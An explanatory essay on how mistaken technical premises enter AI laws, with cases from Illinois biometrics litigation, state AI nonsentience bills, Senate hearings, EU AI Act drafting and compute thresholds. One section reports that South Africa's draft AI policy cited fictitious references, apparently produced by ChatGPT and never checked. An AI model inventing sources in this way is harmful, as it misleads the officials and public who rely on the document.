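# Mistaken technical premises in AI law: how they get in, why they last and how they are corrected

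## How a law carries a technical premise

A technical premise is a claim about how a technology works or what it can do that a legal rule depends on. A speed limit outside a school, for example, depends on a premise about braking distances. Laws on artificial intelligence depend on many such premises, and legislators wrote most of these laws while the technology was changing from year to year. According to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, Congress first put a legal definition of AI into a bill in 2018. The European Union adopted its general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, and American states have since passed their own AI laws.

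Some of the claims in these laws are mistaken. A mistaken claim can result in a rule that requires companies to do something impossible, or that fails to cover the systems its drafters had in mind. But if the rule doesn't depend on the claim, it may still work well. To tell whether the mistake matters, a reader has to know where the claim appears in the law.

### The parts of a statute and of a regulation

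American statutes tend to follow a common order. One example is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Section 5 holds the findings, which are statements, mostly of fact, that the legislature votes into the text along with everything else. They impose no duties, so no one can violate them. Section 10 holds the definitions, which settle what counts as a "biometric identifier" and so whom the rest of the Act affects. Section 15 holds operative provisions, the parts that create duties, rights or powers. Before collecting people's biometrics, a company must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and must get a written release. Section 20 lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue for at least $1,000 if the company was negligent and at least $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on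 purpose.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. It opens with numbered paragraphs called recitals, which give the reasons for the law. The AI Act as adopted has 180 of them. The articles follow, with the definitions near the start and the duties after them, and annexes hold lists and technical detail. Recitals create no duties, but judges consult them when an article is unclear.

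Drafters on both sides of the Atlantic also use presumptions. Under a presumption, a court or regulator must treat one thing as shown once somebody has shown another. Under the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a 2026 Missouri House bill, a company would have demonstrated "proper oversight" of its AI system by following state standards based on the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards. Where the state had no standards, following the framework itself would have been enough. The technical premise is that companies that follow the framework control their systems in practice.

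A feasibility qualifier limits a duty to what the technology allows. Article 50 of the AI Act, for example, obliges companies to mark AI-generated content by means that are effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The legislature leaves it to whoever applies the law later to decide what is possible, but it still assumes that something useful will be.

### Stated, fixed or assumed

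Legislators can state a premise outright. In recital 133 of the AI Act, they assert that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI-generated content from authentic content. Anyone can check this claim, which the legislators use to justify the marking duty in Article 50.

A law can also build a premise into a number or a definition, where it is harder to see. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. This threshold relies on the premise that capability tracks computation, but no sentence in the article states that premise for a reader to dispute.

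Definitions also carry technical premises. One of the five alternative descriptions of AI in the 2018 defence act covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", which treats working alone as a mark of AI. Cavello and colleagues found that drafters had reused wording wholesale across laws with quite different goals, with little sign that anyone had examined the assumptions that came with it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition many legislatures borrow, had to revise its text after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to be sure of covering systems that generate content. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2019, needed no such revision because its drafters had based the definition on automated decisions and their effects.

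A premise that nobody wrote down is the hardest to spot. The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which protects the public only if those people notice when the system errs. Garcia, Tursman and colleagues give two older cases in the handbook's online edition. Early American telecommunications law was written on the assumption that a telephone network opens a dedicated circuit for each voice call, and regulators then struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. Early internet copyright law was likewise written on the assumption that a central company could receive a complaint and remove a file, which suited large platforms but worked badly where users pass files directly to one another.

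### Legislative facts and their defects

In 1942 Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, named claims of this sort legislative facts, meaning general facts about the world on which a rule rests. He distinguished them from adjudicative facts, which concern the parties to one case. Whether an amusement park scanned a particular boy's thumb is an adjudicative fact, and a court settles it with witnesses under rules of evidence. The claim that a stolen fingerprint leaves its owner helpless is one of legislative fact, which a legislature settles by voting. Its committees may or may not hear experts, no opposing lawyer has to be heard, and a majority can adopt a sentence that nobody checked. Judges rely on legislative facts too, but Rule 201, the federal rule on facts that judges may accept without proof, covers only adjudicative facts.

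Such a premise can be wrong, stale or disputed. It is wrong if people who knew the field could have corrected it when the law was enacted. It is stale if it was reasonable then but has since become untrue, as with premises about the circuit-switched telephone network. It is disputed if informed people still disagree about it. The difference matters for assigning blame, and more for choosing a remedy. Better testimony before the vote would have caught a wrong premise but not a stale one. Neither better testimony nor a later correction can yet resolve a disputed premise, so drafters have to choose whether to write as though it were settled.

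Many sentences in statutes look like factual claims but are not. Two tests classify most of them. If the vote itself makes a sentence true, it is a legal stipulation, and the legislature cannot be mistaken about it. If the vote does not make it true and no evidence could show it to be false, it is a value judgment, and people may reject it without anyone having got a fact wrong. Any other sentence is a claim of fact. In 1897, for example, the Indiana House voted 67 to 0 for a bill containing a false method for squaring the circle. The Senate shelved the bill, but enacting it would not have made the method correct.

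The findings in Illinois's biometrics law mix judgments with factual claims. *Illinois Statutes Chapter 740. Civil Liabilities § 14/5*, as printed by FindLaw, includes a finding that regulating biometrics will serve the public welfare, which is mostly a judgment. Another finding, that many people are deterred from transactions that use biometrics, is factual and looks outdated now that people unlock their phones with a finger or a face. A third is that an overwhelming majority of the public is "weary" of biometrics tied to their finances. The drafters presumably meant "wary", but the text still had "weary" in 2025.

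### Declaring AI nonsentient

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to deny AI legal status, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted laws that bar AI systems from being legal persons, that is, from holding rights and duties of their own. Tennessee's became law in April 2026. According to its official caption, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), it provides only that "person" in the state code does not include artificial intelligence, software or any kind of machine. Tennessee cannot be wrong about this, because the law only stipulates what a word means in the state's own code.

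Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further. Section 1357.02 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It would also bar them from being granted personhood or "considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The ban on personhood is a stipulation like Tennessee's, but the nonsentience clause is different because a legislature can't settle by vote whether a machine has experiences.

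Researchers treat AI consciousness as a question open to evidence, though they disagree about what evidence would count. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), by Tony Rost, who directs a group called The Harder Problem, cites a survey answered by 582 AI researchers. Their median answer put the probability of AI systems having inner experience of some kind within ten years at 25 to 30 percent. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, so Ohio's clause may well be true of today's software. But the bill defines AI to include any system that simulates humanlike cognition, whatever its label, and lists superintelligence among the labels. Read as a statement of fact, the clause is therefore also a forecast about machines that nobody has built, on a point that specialists dispute.

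A respectable defence of the clause is that the words "for all purposes under the laws" may mark a legal fiction, as when the law treats a company as a person though nobody believes it is one. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research staff, paraphrases the clause as making AI systems nonsentient "for all legal purposes". On that reading, Ohio would be making no claim about whether machines have an inner life. The sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, does make such a claim. AI Frontiers reports his view that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient", which he bases on the religious belief that only humans bear the image of God. No experiment could count against that belief, so his reason fails the second question, although the sentence in the bill passes it.

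Every duty in the Ohio bill would work as before without the nonsentience clause. Strohacker presents the bans on AI marriage, company office and property as following from the clause, and the Missouri House's summary of its own bill makes the same inference with the words "As a result". The inference is poor, because corporations feel nothing and still own property and pay fines. The liability rules don't need the clause either. Other sections of the Ohio bill make the owner or user answerable for harm and bar any attempt to hold the AI system liable, which meets the worry behind many of these bills, that companies will blame their software. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a proposal that addresses this worry directly by providing that AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability.

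Missouri's drafters also put the premise into a definition. They defined "emergent properties" as unprogrammed or adaptive behaviour that "appears to mimic human sentience", and so assumed that the behaviour is mimicry. Ohio's drafters defined the same term more neutrally. Neither bill uses the term outside its definition.

None of the bills with a nonsentience clause had become law by the autumn of 2026. Missouri's cleared a House committee 10 to 0 but died when the legislature adjourned, according to Ungovr, a site that follows state law. Ohio's had three hearings in the autumn of 2025. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* names six people, including the sponsor and representatives of a trade association and a campaign group for medical freedom, and none has an affiliation in consciousness research. A year later, the Ohio General Assembly's status page,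 *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, still showed the bill in its first committee. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that Ohio lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.

### A finding at work in Illinois

The Illinois Act, unlike the Ohio bill, has been litigated, and one of its findings came before the courts too. The legislature found that a stolen social security number can be changed, but that biometrics are unique to the body, so "once compromised, the individual has no recourse".

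In 2014 Alexander Rosenbach, aged 14, visited a Six Flags park in Illinois on a school trip and scanned his thumb to collect a season pass. According to the complaint, Six Flags did not give him or his mother written notice or ask for a release. His mother sued on his behalf and alleged no other injury. An appellate court held that a merely "technical" violation does not make a person "aggrieved". The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), holding that a plaintiff need not show any harm beyond the violation itself.

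The court reached this result mostly without relying on the finding. It cited a 1913 Illinois decision, under which a person is aggrieved when someone invades a legal right, and dictionaries that define the word similarly. It also noted that the legislature had required actual damage in a consumer fraud law and could have done so here. The justices then quoted the "no recourse" finding to support the reading they had already reached. They returned to the premise when they explained the law's purpose, writing that any cost of compliance was likely to be insignificant compared with the "substantial and irreversible harm" of a leak. Without the finding, the holding would very probably stand, but the explanation of why people should be able to sue before anything bad has happened would be weaker.

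The finding is about half right. A person cannot replace a face or a thumb. But a system that recognises thumbs can store a template, a set of measurements, instead of a picture, and can scramble it with a secret that differs from system to system. If a thief copies the scrambled template, the operator can cancel it, change the secret and enrol the same thumb again, and the stolen copy will no longer match anything. Researchers at IBM described such "cancelable" biometrics in 2001, seven years before Illinois passed its law. By 2017 NIST's draft guidance on digital identity required such methods wherever a central service does the matching, as Pomcor's *Comments on the Recommended Use of Biometrics* (2017) explains. Elaine Newton, a standards lead at NIST, said on an industry webinar that the revision tried to address "the ability to revoke a biometric", as Identity Week reported in *NIST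 updates biometric requirements in digital ID doc*.

Revocation has limits, which support the legislature's position. It works only if the company built it in, and a customer at a turnstile cannot check that. It does nothing once a thief has the raw image or has copied the finger from a print left on a glass. The victim then depends on each system's ability to detect a fake, or on a second safeguard such as a card.

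The other half of the comparison overstates how easily a Social Security number can be replaced. The Social Security Administration issues replacement numbers only in limited circumstances, and the Illinois General Assembly itself found, in *20 ILCS 4040/5*, that disclosing a number creates a substantial risk of identity theft. "No recourse" was therefore an overstatement when the law passed. An accurate finding, that recourse is limited and mostly up to the company, would have supported the notice and consent requirements about equally well.

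Nobody had occasion to point this out in *Rosenbach* because the case reached the justices as a question of law, before any trial, with no experts and no evidence about templates. The justices also added their own legislative fact, that "compliance should not be difficult". In his blog post *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), the law professor Eric Goldman criticized a similar claim, that Six Flags could easily have got consent, as unsupported. His counterexample was face recognition in photographs, where an online service has no practical way to ask the strangers in the picture for consent.

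## How mistaken premises get into bills

The judges in *Rosenbach* largely accepted the Illinois legislature's account of biometrics. Legislators, in turn, get most of their technical claims from other people. Witnesses make claims at hearings, staff write briefing papers, and drafters copy definitions from earlier texts. Someone could check the claim at each step, but often everyone assumes that someone else has.

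### What witnesses tell senators

Congress has few means of testing what a witness says about technology. The committee's majority party picks most of the witnesses, and each member has only a few minutes to question them. Lying to Congress is a crime, but the law doesn't cover honest forecasts that prove too optimistic. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyer can cross-examine an expert, but a mistake at a hearing goes unchallenged unless a committee member or another witness notices it and finds time to object.

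Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings called "Oversight of AI", which a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation, read the testimony in passages of about three lines, grouped these by theme and wrote memos on recurring ideas. The analysis is one reader's interpretation and includes no counts, so it can show that an idea came up at the hearings, but not how common it was or how many witnesses disagreed.

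Leach found that industry witnesses put forward three ideas that senators shared. The first two are that AI will bring enormous benefits and that its advance is inevitable. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building AI in line with the country's values and need light regulation to stay ahead of China.

The best example in the study concerns the benefits of AI. At the first hearing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, left out that qualification and listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". Academics could be as imprecise as executives. Stuart Russell, a computer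 scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about the dangers of AI, put the cash value of AI with general human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more without telling the senators how he reached that figure.

Leach's other examples are weaker evidence that senators learned these ideas from industry, because in several of them the senator spoke before the industry witness. Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, and William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party, but the executive whom Leach quotes against Chinese-style regulation didn't appear until the fifth. Senators may well have picked up these ideas earlier, from lobbyists or the news, but the hearings aren't evidence of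 that.

Leach also overstates industry's share of the witnesses. The text puts it at ten of sixteen, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them simply as tech industry. Another five had a mixed or former connection to the industry, among them a professor with business interests and a researcher who had left OpenAI. The remaining eight included professors, media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Industry executives made up a larger share, five of nine witnesses, in the three hearings on how to regulate AI in general.

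The claim of inevitability matters most for lawmaking, because legislators won't try to prevent something they believe can't be prevented. Dally gave a technical reason for the claim, which is that the algorithms are public and software can be sent across the world at the press of a button. That is true of published algorithms and of models released for anyone to copy, but training the largest models takes computing infrastructure that very few companies own. Leach cites researchers who found that nearly every AI start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for that infrastructure. A government could therefore restrict the largest training runs, whether or not doing so would be wise.

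Blumenthal, by contrast, was predicting politics, not describing technology, when he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He had also heard the other side, because two of the three witnesses that day, Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Leach concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power, but their proposals don't fit that conclusion. Altman had suggested at the first hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. In September 2023 Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that included a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Within four months, a witness's proposal had entered a legislative outline,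 along with the premise that a regulator can identify dangerous models by how capable they are.

It would be a mistake to discount a claim simply because a company made it. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators to write rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself, which Leach treats as part of an industry narrative. But Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, reached much the same conclusion on technical grounds. (Barocas works at Microsoft, though the paper's other authors were at universities.)

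### Briefing papers and borrowed definitions

Committee staff explain more of the technology to legislators than witnesses do. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote members a background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), for a hearing in May 2025. To explain how the technology works, they cited web pages from IBM on machine learning, OpenAI on language models and Netflix on recommendation systems, all companies with a commercial interest in it. For the technology's failures, they relied on medical journals, investigative reporting and, repeatedly, *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book by two Princeton researchers. Most of the paper is sound, and staff with little time could have chosen much worse sources.

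The staff document contains small mistakes of the kind that end up in bills. The staff described "predictive AI" as trained on small, specific data sets, but their example was Netflix, which learns from the viewing habits of hundreds of millions of people. They told members that AI means mimicking human intelligence, while a footnote on the same page quoted California's statutory definition, adopted in 2024, which does not mention humans. They also divided AI into automated decision systems, which they called relatively simple tools for narrow predictions, and "frontier models" that do many things. Wang and Barocas point out that companies can use general models for hiring, lending and housing decisions too. A bill that closely followed the staff's division could fail to cover an employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants.

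In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared how eleven documents define "agentic AI" with the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. The term means software that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. They concluded that all eleven documents get the technology wrong. Only one of the documents, the EU's AI Act, is binding law. Most of the others are official guidance and principles, but they also include an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

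Osmond and Jego's argument depends on how an agent works. An agent is usually a language model inside an ordinary program. The model writes text, and the program treats part of it as a request to use a tool, such as a database search. The program runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is done. Osmond and Jego say that the risk lies in the loop and in the permissions that developers attach to it, so regulators should look there and not at the model's supposed thoughts. That is good advice, since an inspector can read a list of permissions. Some of their four criticisms of the definitions are stronger than others.

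One mistaken premise, which has been called architectural conflation, is that agentic AI requires several agents working together. The European Commission's report on agentic AI and a guidance page from the EU's data protection supervisor both define the term this way. A rule built on those definitions would miss a single model that runs in a loop and can write to a live database, even though such a model can do a lot of damage alone.

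The charge of anthropomorphism is much more open to dispute. Osmond and Jego object to official texts which say that agents reason, plan or decide, because a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. But a description of the mechanism doesn't settle whether "planning" is a fair name for what the whole system does, any more than a description of neurons settles it for people. Their own proposed definition describes the system as "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". They also make a technical mistake when they write that a model predicts tokens in order to minimise a loss function. Developers minimise this function, a measure of error, during training by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, and the process has ended by the time a model is deployed with fixed weights.

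Osmond and Jego make a related claim that would matter more if a legislature believed it. They write that an agent is strictly bound by its tools and by its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Tools do set a hard limit, but a system prompt is only text that the model usually follows. They know this, because they dismiss the academic working paper's scheme for making AI agents check their actions against a treaty as "merely advanced prompt engineering" and no real constraint. That contradicts their claim about system prompts and is much nearer the truth. The data protection supervisor warns that an agent might find new uses for personal data. This is a reasonable worry about any agent with broad access to a database, though Osmond and Jego treat it as a confusion.

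The AI Act refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which is vague but not false. Osmond and Jego call this a fallacy because the step from answering once to running in a loop is a difference in kind. They are right about that step, but autonomy still has degrees, since two agents with the same loop can differ in how many steps they take before a person has to confirm, how long they run and what they may access or change. Osmond and Jego use degrees themselves. They call some systems "highly agentic" and complain that regulators create a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents by defining agentic AI as Level 4 or 5, although none of the eleven definitions they quote mentions such levels. One of their yardsticks is an Anthropic study on measuring agent autonomy.

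Osmond and Jego's last criticism is that officials mistake stored notes for learning. The government of New South Wales, for example, describes agents that adapt continuously through learning. In most deployed agents the model's weights stay fixed, and the apparent memory is text that the program saves and later adds to the model's input. The correction is useful, but Osmond and Jego are wrong to add that the system "has not changed at all", because an agent with a year of saved notes can behave quite differently from the same agent on its first day, even though the model is the same. Lawyers can avoid this dispute by asking what effect a change has. The 2021 draft of the AI Act defined a "substantial modification" as a change that affects whether the system complies with the rules, whatever part of it has changed.

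Osmond and Jego say the mistaken premises got in mainly because lawyers, civil servants and diplomats wrote the frameworks without meaningful participation by engineers. They offer no evidence on who drafted any of the eleven documents, and the explanation is implausible for one of them, the risk framework from NIST, which develops technical standards. It also fits badly with their own survey. The Commission's report describes agentic AI as focused on "autonomous decision-making and action" and able to "set goals, plan, and execute tasks". The same phrases appear in the Google Cloud documentation that Osmond and Jego use as a yardstick, so whoever wrote the report was apparently familiar with the industry's own descriptions.

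Copying from earlier texts explains more of the pattern. Osmond and Jego mention it as a secondary cause: the G7 carried forward the OECD's definition from a time when AI systems mostly took an input and returned one output. Cavello and colleagues found that American drafters also copy earlier texts. Involving an engineer in the drafting would help only if someone asked the engineer to check the text before it was copied.

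### South Africa's missing sources

Drafters can also cite evidence that does not exist. On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Such a policy comes before legislation. The government later withdrew the draft because of fake AI-generated sources, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Reuters also reported that the draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority, along with tax breaks, subsidies and an insurance "superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI.

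The draft ran to 86 pages and listed 67 references. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. The next day the news site News24 published its own check. Its *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that at least six of the references were invented. One cited an *AI Policy Journal* that the reporters looked for and could not find. Others cited real journals, whose editors confirmed, when the reporters wrote to them, that they had never published the articles.

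The department first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. On 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft. He said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that the most likely explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had verified (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and a notice in the official gazette completed it on 12 June, according to ITWeb (2026).

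On 26 May the minister and his officials explained themselves to a parliamentary committee. Moonstone reports that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the fictitious ones came from it. Asked whether the government had the ability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi told the committee, "The truth of the matter is we don't." The draft had passed through internal review and cabinet without anyone looking up the references. Malatsi later acknowledged this in the words Whitehead (2026) used as a headline, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

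Drafters can't rely on an article they haven't read, and nobody can have read these. At least six entries in the list were therefore added to make the text look researched. The department's first defence is half right, because removing references that supported nothing changes nothing in the policy, but the claims they appeared to support never had that support.

The affair does not show that the policy's content was mistaken. News24 checked the references, not the proposals, and whether a compensation fund is a good idea does not depend on whether the *AI Policy Journal* exists. Dludla (2026), reporting on the committee session for Reuters, notes Malatsi's point that much of the content had not been significantly challenged. That is weak reassurance, since the public had only 16 days with the draft before he withdrew it.

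Malatsi appointed a temporary panel of seven unpaid outside experts to review the draft, but the department is still doing the drafting. The panel's tasks include checking the evidence and, Dludla writes, replacing flawed citations. Finding new sources for conclusions that officials have already written is a poor way to learn whether those conclusions are true, though the panel can also recommend removing them. The timetable has slipped too. In May the department promised a new draft for comment in January 2027. By October it planned to reach cabinet by March and invite comments only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In November, MPs were considering a dedicated AI law, but officials told them they had no mandate to brief MPs on the redraft, as Whitehead reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI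 Policy Redraft* (2026).

### Two premises in the draft AI Act

Checking sometimes works before a law passes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member governments, meeting in the Council, then spent about three years amending it. They softened one technical premise and had to work around another.

The first mistaken premise was about data. Article 10(3) of the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) required the data sets behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete", but no large data set is free of errors or complete. A month before the proposal, a team led by MIT researchers had estimated that about 6 percent of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled images in the field. Completeness is no easier to achieve, because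 there is always another accent or skin condition to include. The proposal put breaches of Article 10 in its highest band of fines, up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover. By the classification used earlier, the premise was wrong rather than stale, because people in the field could have corrected it when the proposal was published.

Trade associations and academic lawyers said the proposed EU AI Act set an unattainable standard by requiring data to be free of errors and complete. Governments raised concerns too, in written comments that the Council asked for by 26 October 2021. Belgium wanted to test the proposal first on companies that run AI systems, to improve its "actual feasibility and enforceability", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Bulgaria put the data requirements among the first points it took up, according to the Council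 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). The drafters already had a better version in a recital, which asked for data free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose of the system", but the article itself lacked that limit.

By December 2022, when the governments agreed their joint position, they had added "to the best extent possible". Parliament's version of June 2023 asked for data "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* sets the successive texts side by side. The adopted wording, in *Article 10*, combines them by requiring data sets to be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", error-free and complete for the system's purpose. The recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* now matches it. The duty can now be met, but it is harder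 to enforce because someone has to decide in each case how clean the data could have been.

The proposal's whole design relied on a second premise, that every AI system has an intended purpose. It defined this purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Five other definitions in the same article refer to this one, including those of performance, foreseeable misuse and substantial modification. Whether a system counted as high-risk also depended on its purpose. This approach works well for software that screens job applicants, because the provider knows the task, can test the system on it before the sale and warn against other uses.

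Wang and Barocas explain why the scheme suited older, predictive AI. Developers train a predictive model on examples of a single task, then test it on examples they held back, comparing its answers with the known outcomes. Another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. The same model may write a children's story, draft a contract and fix code, and a customer can adapt it further without its maker knowing. Evaluators can learn rather little from a test of general ability about how well the model will do any of these jobs.

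The premise was already incomplete when the Commission wrote it down, because OpenAI had offered its general-purpose model GPT-3 to developers since 2020. ChatGPT, which is usually credited with upsetting the design, was released in November 2022. Few governments pointed out the problem at first. The comments from Hungary, Ireland and France in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) contain no objection to the definition of intended purpose. Ireland complained that the definition of AI was so broad that it could catch ordinary automated processes, and it asked the drafters to treat AI "as a specific capability of a generic system". That phrase comes closer to describing a general-purpose model than anything in the proposal.

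In November 2021 the Council's negotiators added the first provision on general-purpose systems to the EU's draft AI Act. It would mostly have exempted these systems until somebody gave them a regulated purpose. A year later the governments' joint position would instead have extended some of the high-risk requirements to them through later measures. Parliament wrote separate duties for the makers of what it called foundation models. In the last weeks of negotiation France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models and preferred codes of conduct, but they lost most of that argument in the December 2023 deal.

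The adopted Act still regulates AI systems by their intended purpose and adds a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. Makers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training content, whatever anyone later uses the models for. A company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Act therefore has a clear framework, at least for high-risk uses, for a company that wraps somebody else's model in a loop and connects it to a database, although Osmond and Jego say it has none. Their claim that nobody can list in advance the steps an agent will take towards its purpose is stronger.

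Wang and Barocas doubt that the added chapter targets the right thing. They argue that uses of a general model have so little in common that a rule for all of them has to rely on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. Such properties are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. The Act relies on one of them, training computation, in its threshold of 10^25 operations.

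## The training-compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while adjusting a model's weights. The European Union, three American states and South Korea use this number to identify the general-purpose models they want to supervise most closely. The technical premise is that training compute is a usable sign of how capable a model is, and therefore of how dangerous it could be.

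Researchers can measure how well training compute tracks capability. Danger is much harder to measure, and the argument for linking it to compute is mostly that a more capable model can also do more harm. A legislature that writes a fixed threshold into law also assumes that the threshold will keep applying to the same sort of model as training methods improve.

### Counting the operations

The number of operations used to train a language model is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters (or weights) times the number of training tokens. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The chips then work backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations for each one.

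Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure. Llama passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of its training data. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size.

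A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, includes a calculation of this kind for the AI Act. In one small training stage, 16 chips with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 percent of that speed, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 operations. The larger of the two main models took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations in all, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold. If the developers had assumed 30 percent throughout, their total would have been less than half as large. That difference doesn't matter for this model, since even chips at full speed would have reached only 7.1 × 10^23 operations, but it could decide whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

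A model's compute total also depends on where counting starts. The Thomson developers continued the pre-training of an existing model, and their total of about 88,000 chip-hours excludes the compute someone else used to train the original. Under California's law, the original run counts towards the model's total.

### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This threshold was to apply only until the commerce secretary defined which models companies had to report. The order does not explain the figure. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had yet crossed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time,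 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, so the drafters presumably meant to catch the next generation of models. The first public model known to have crossed it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, a month after President Trump rescinded the order.

The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The drafters evidently did not think that one figure suited every kind of model. The states that later adopted the 10^26 threshold did not adopt the biological one.

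California's legislators borrowed the figure first. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It set a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model into a new one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he disputed the premise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous."

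Newsom then commissioned a study from a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, worked the report's findings into a new bill, SB 53, but kept the old compute figure and dropped the $100 million floor, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. SB 53 puts much lighter duties on developers than SB 1047 would have, so a mistaken threshold matters less, and his decision to sign was not simply a change of mind about small models.

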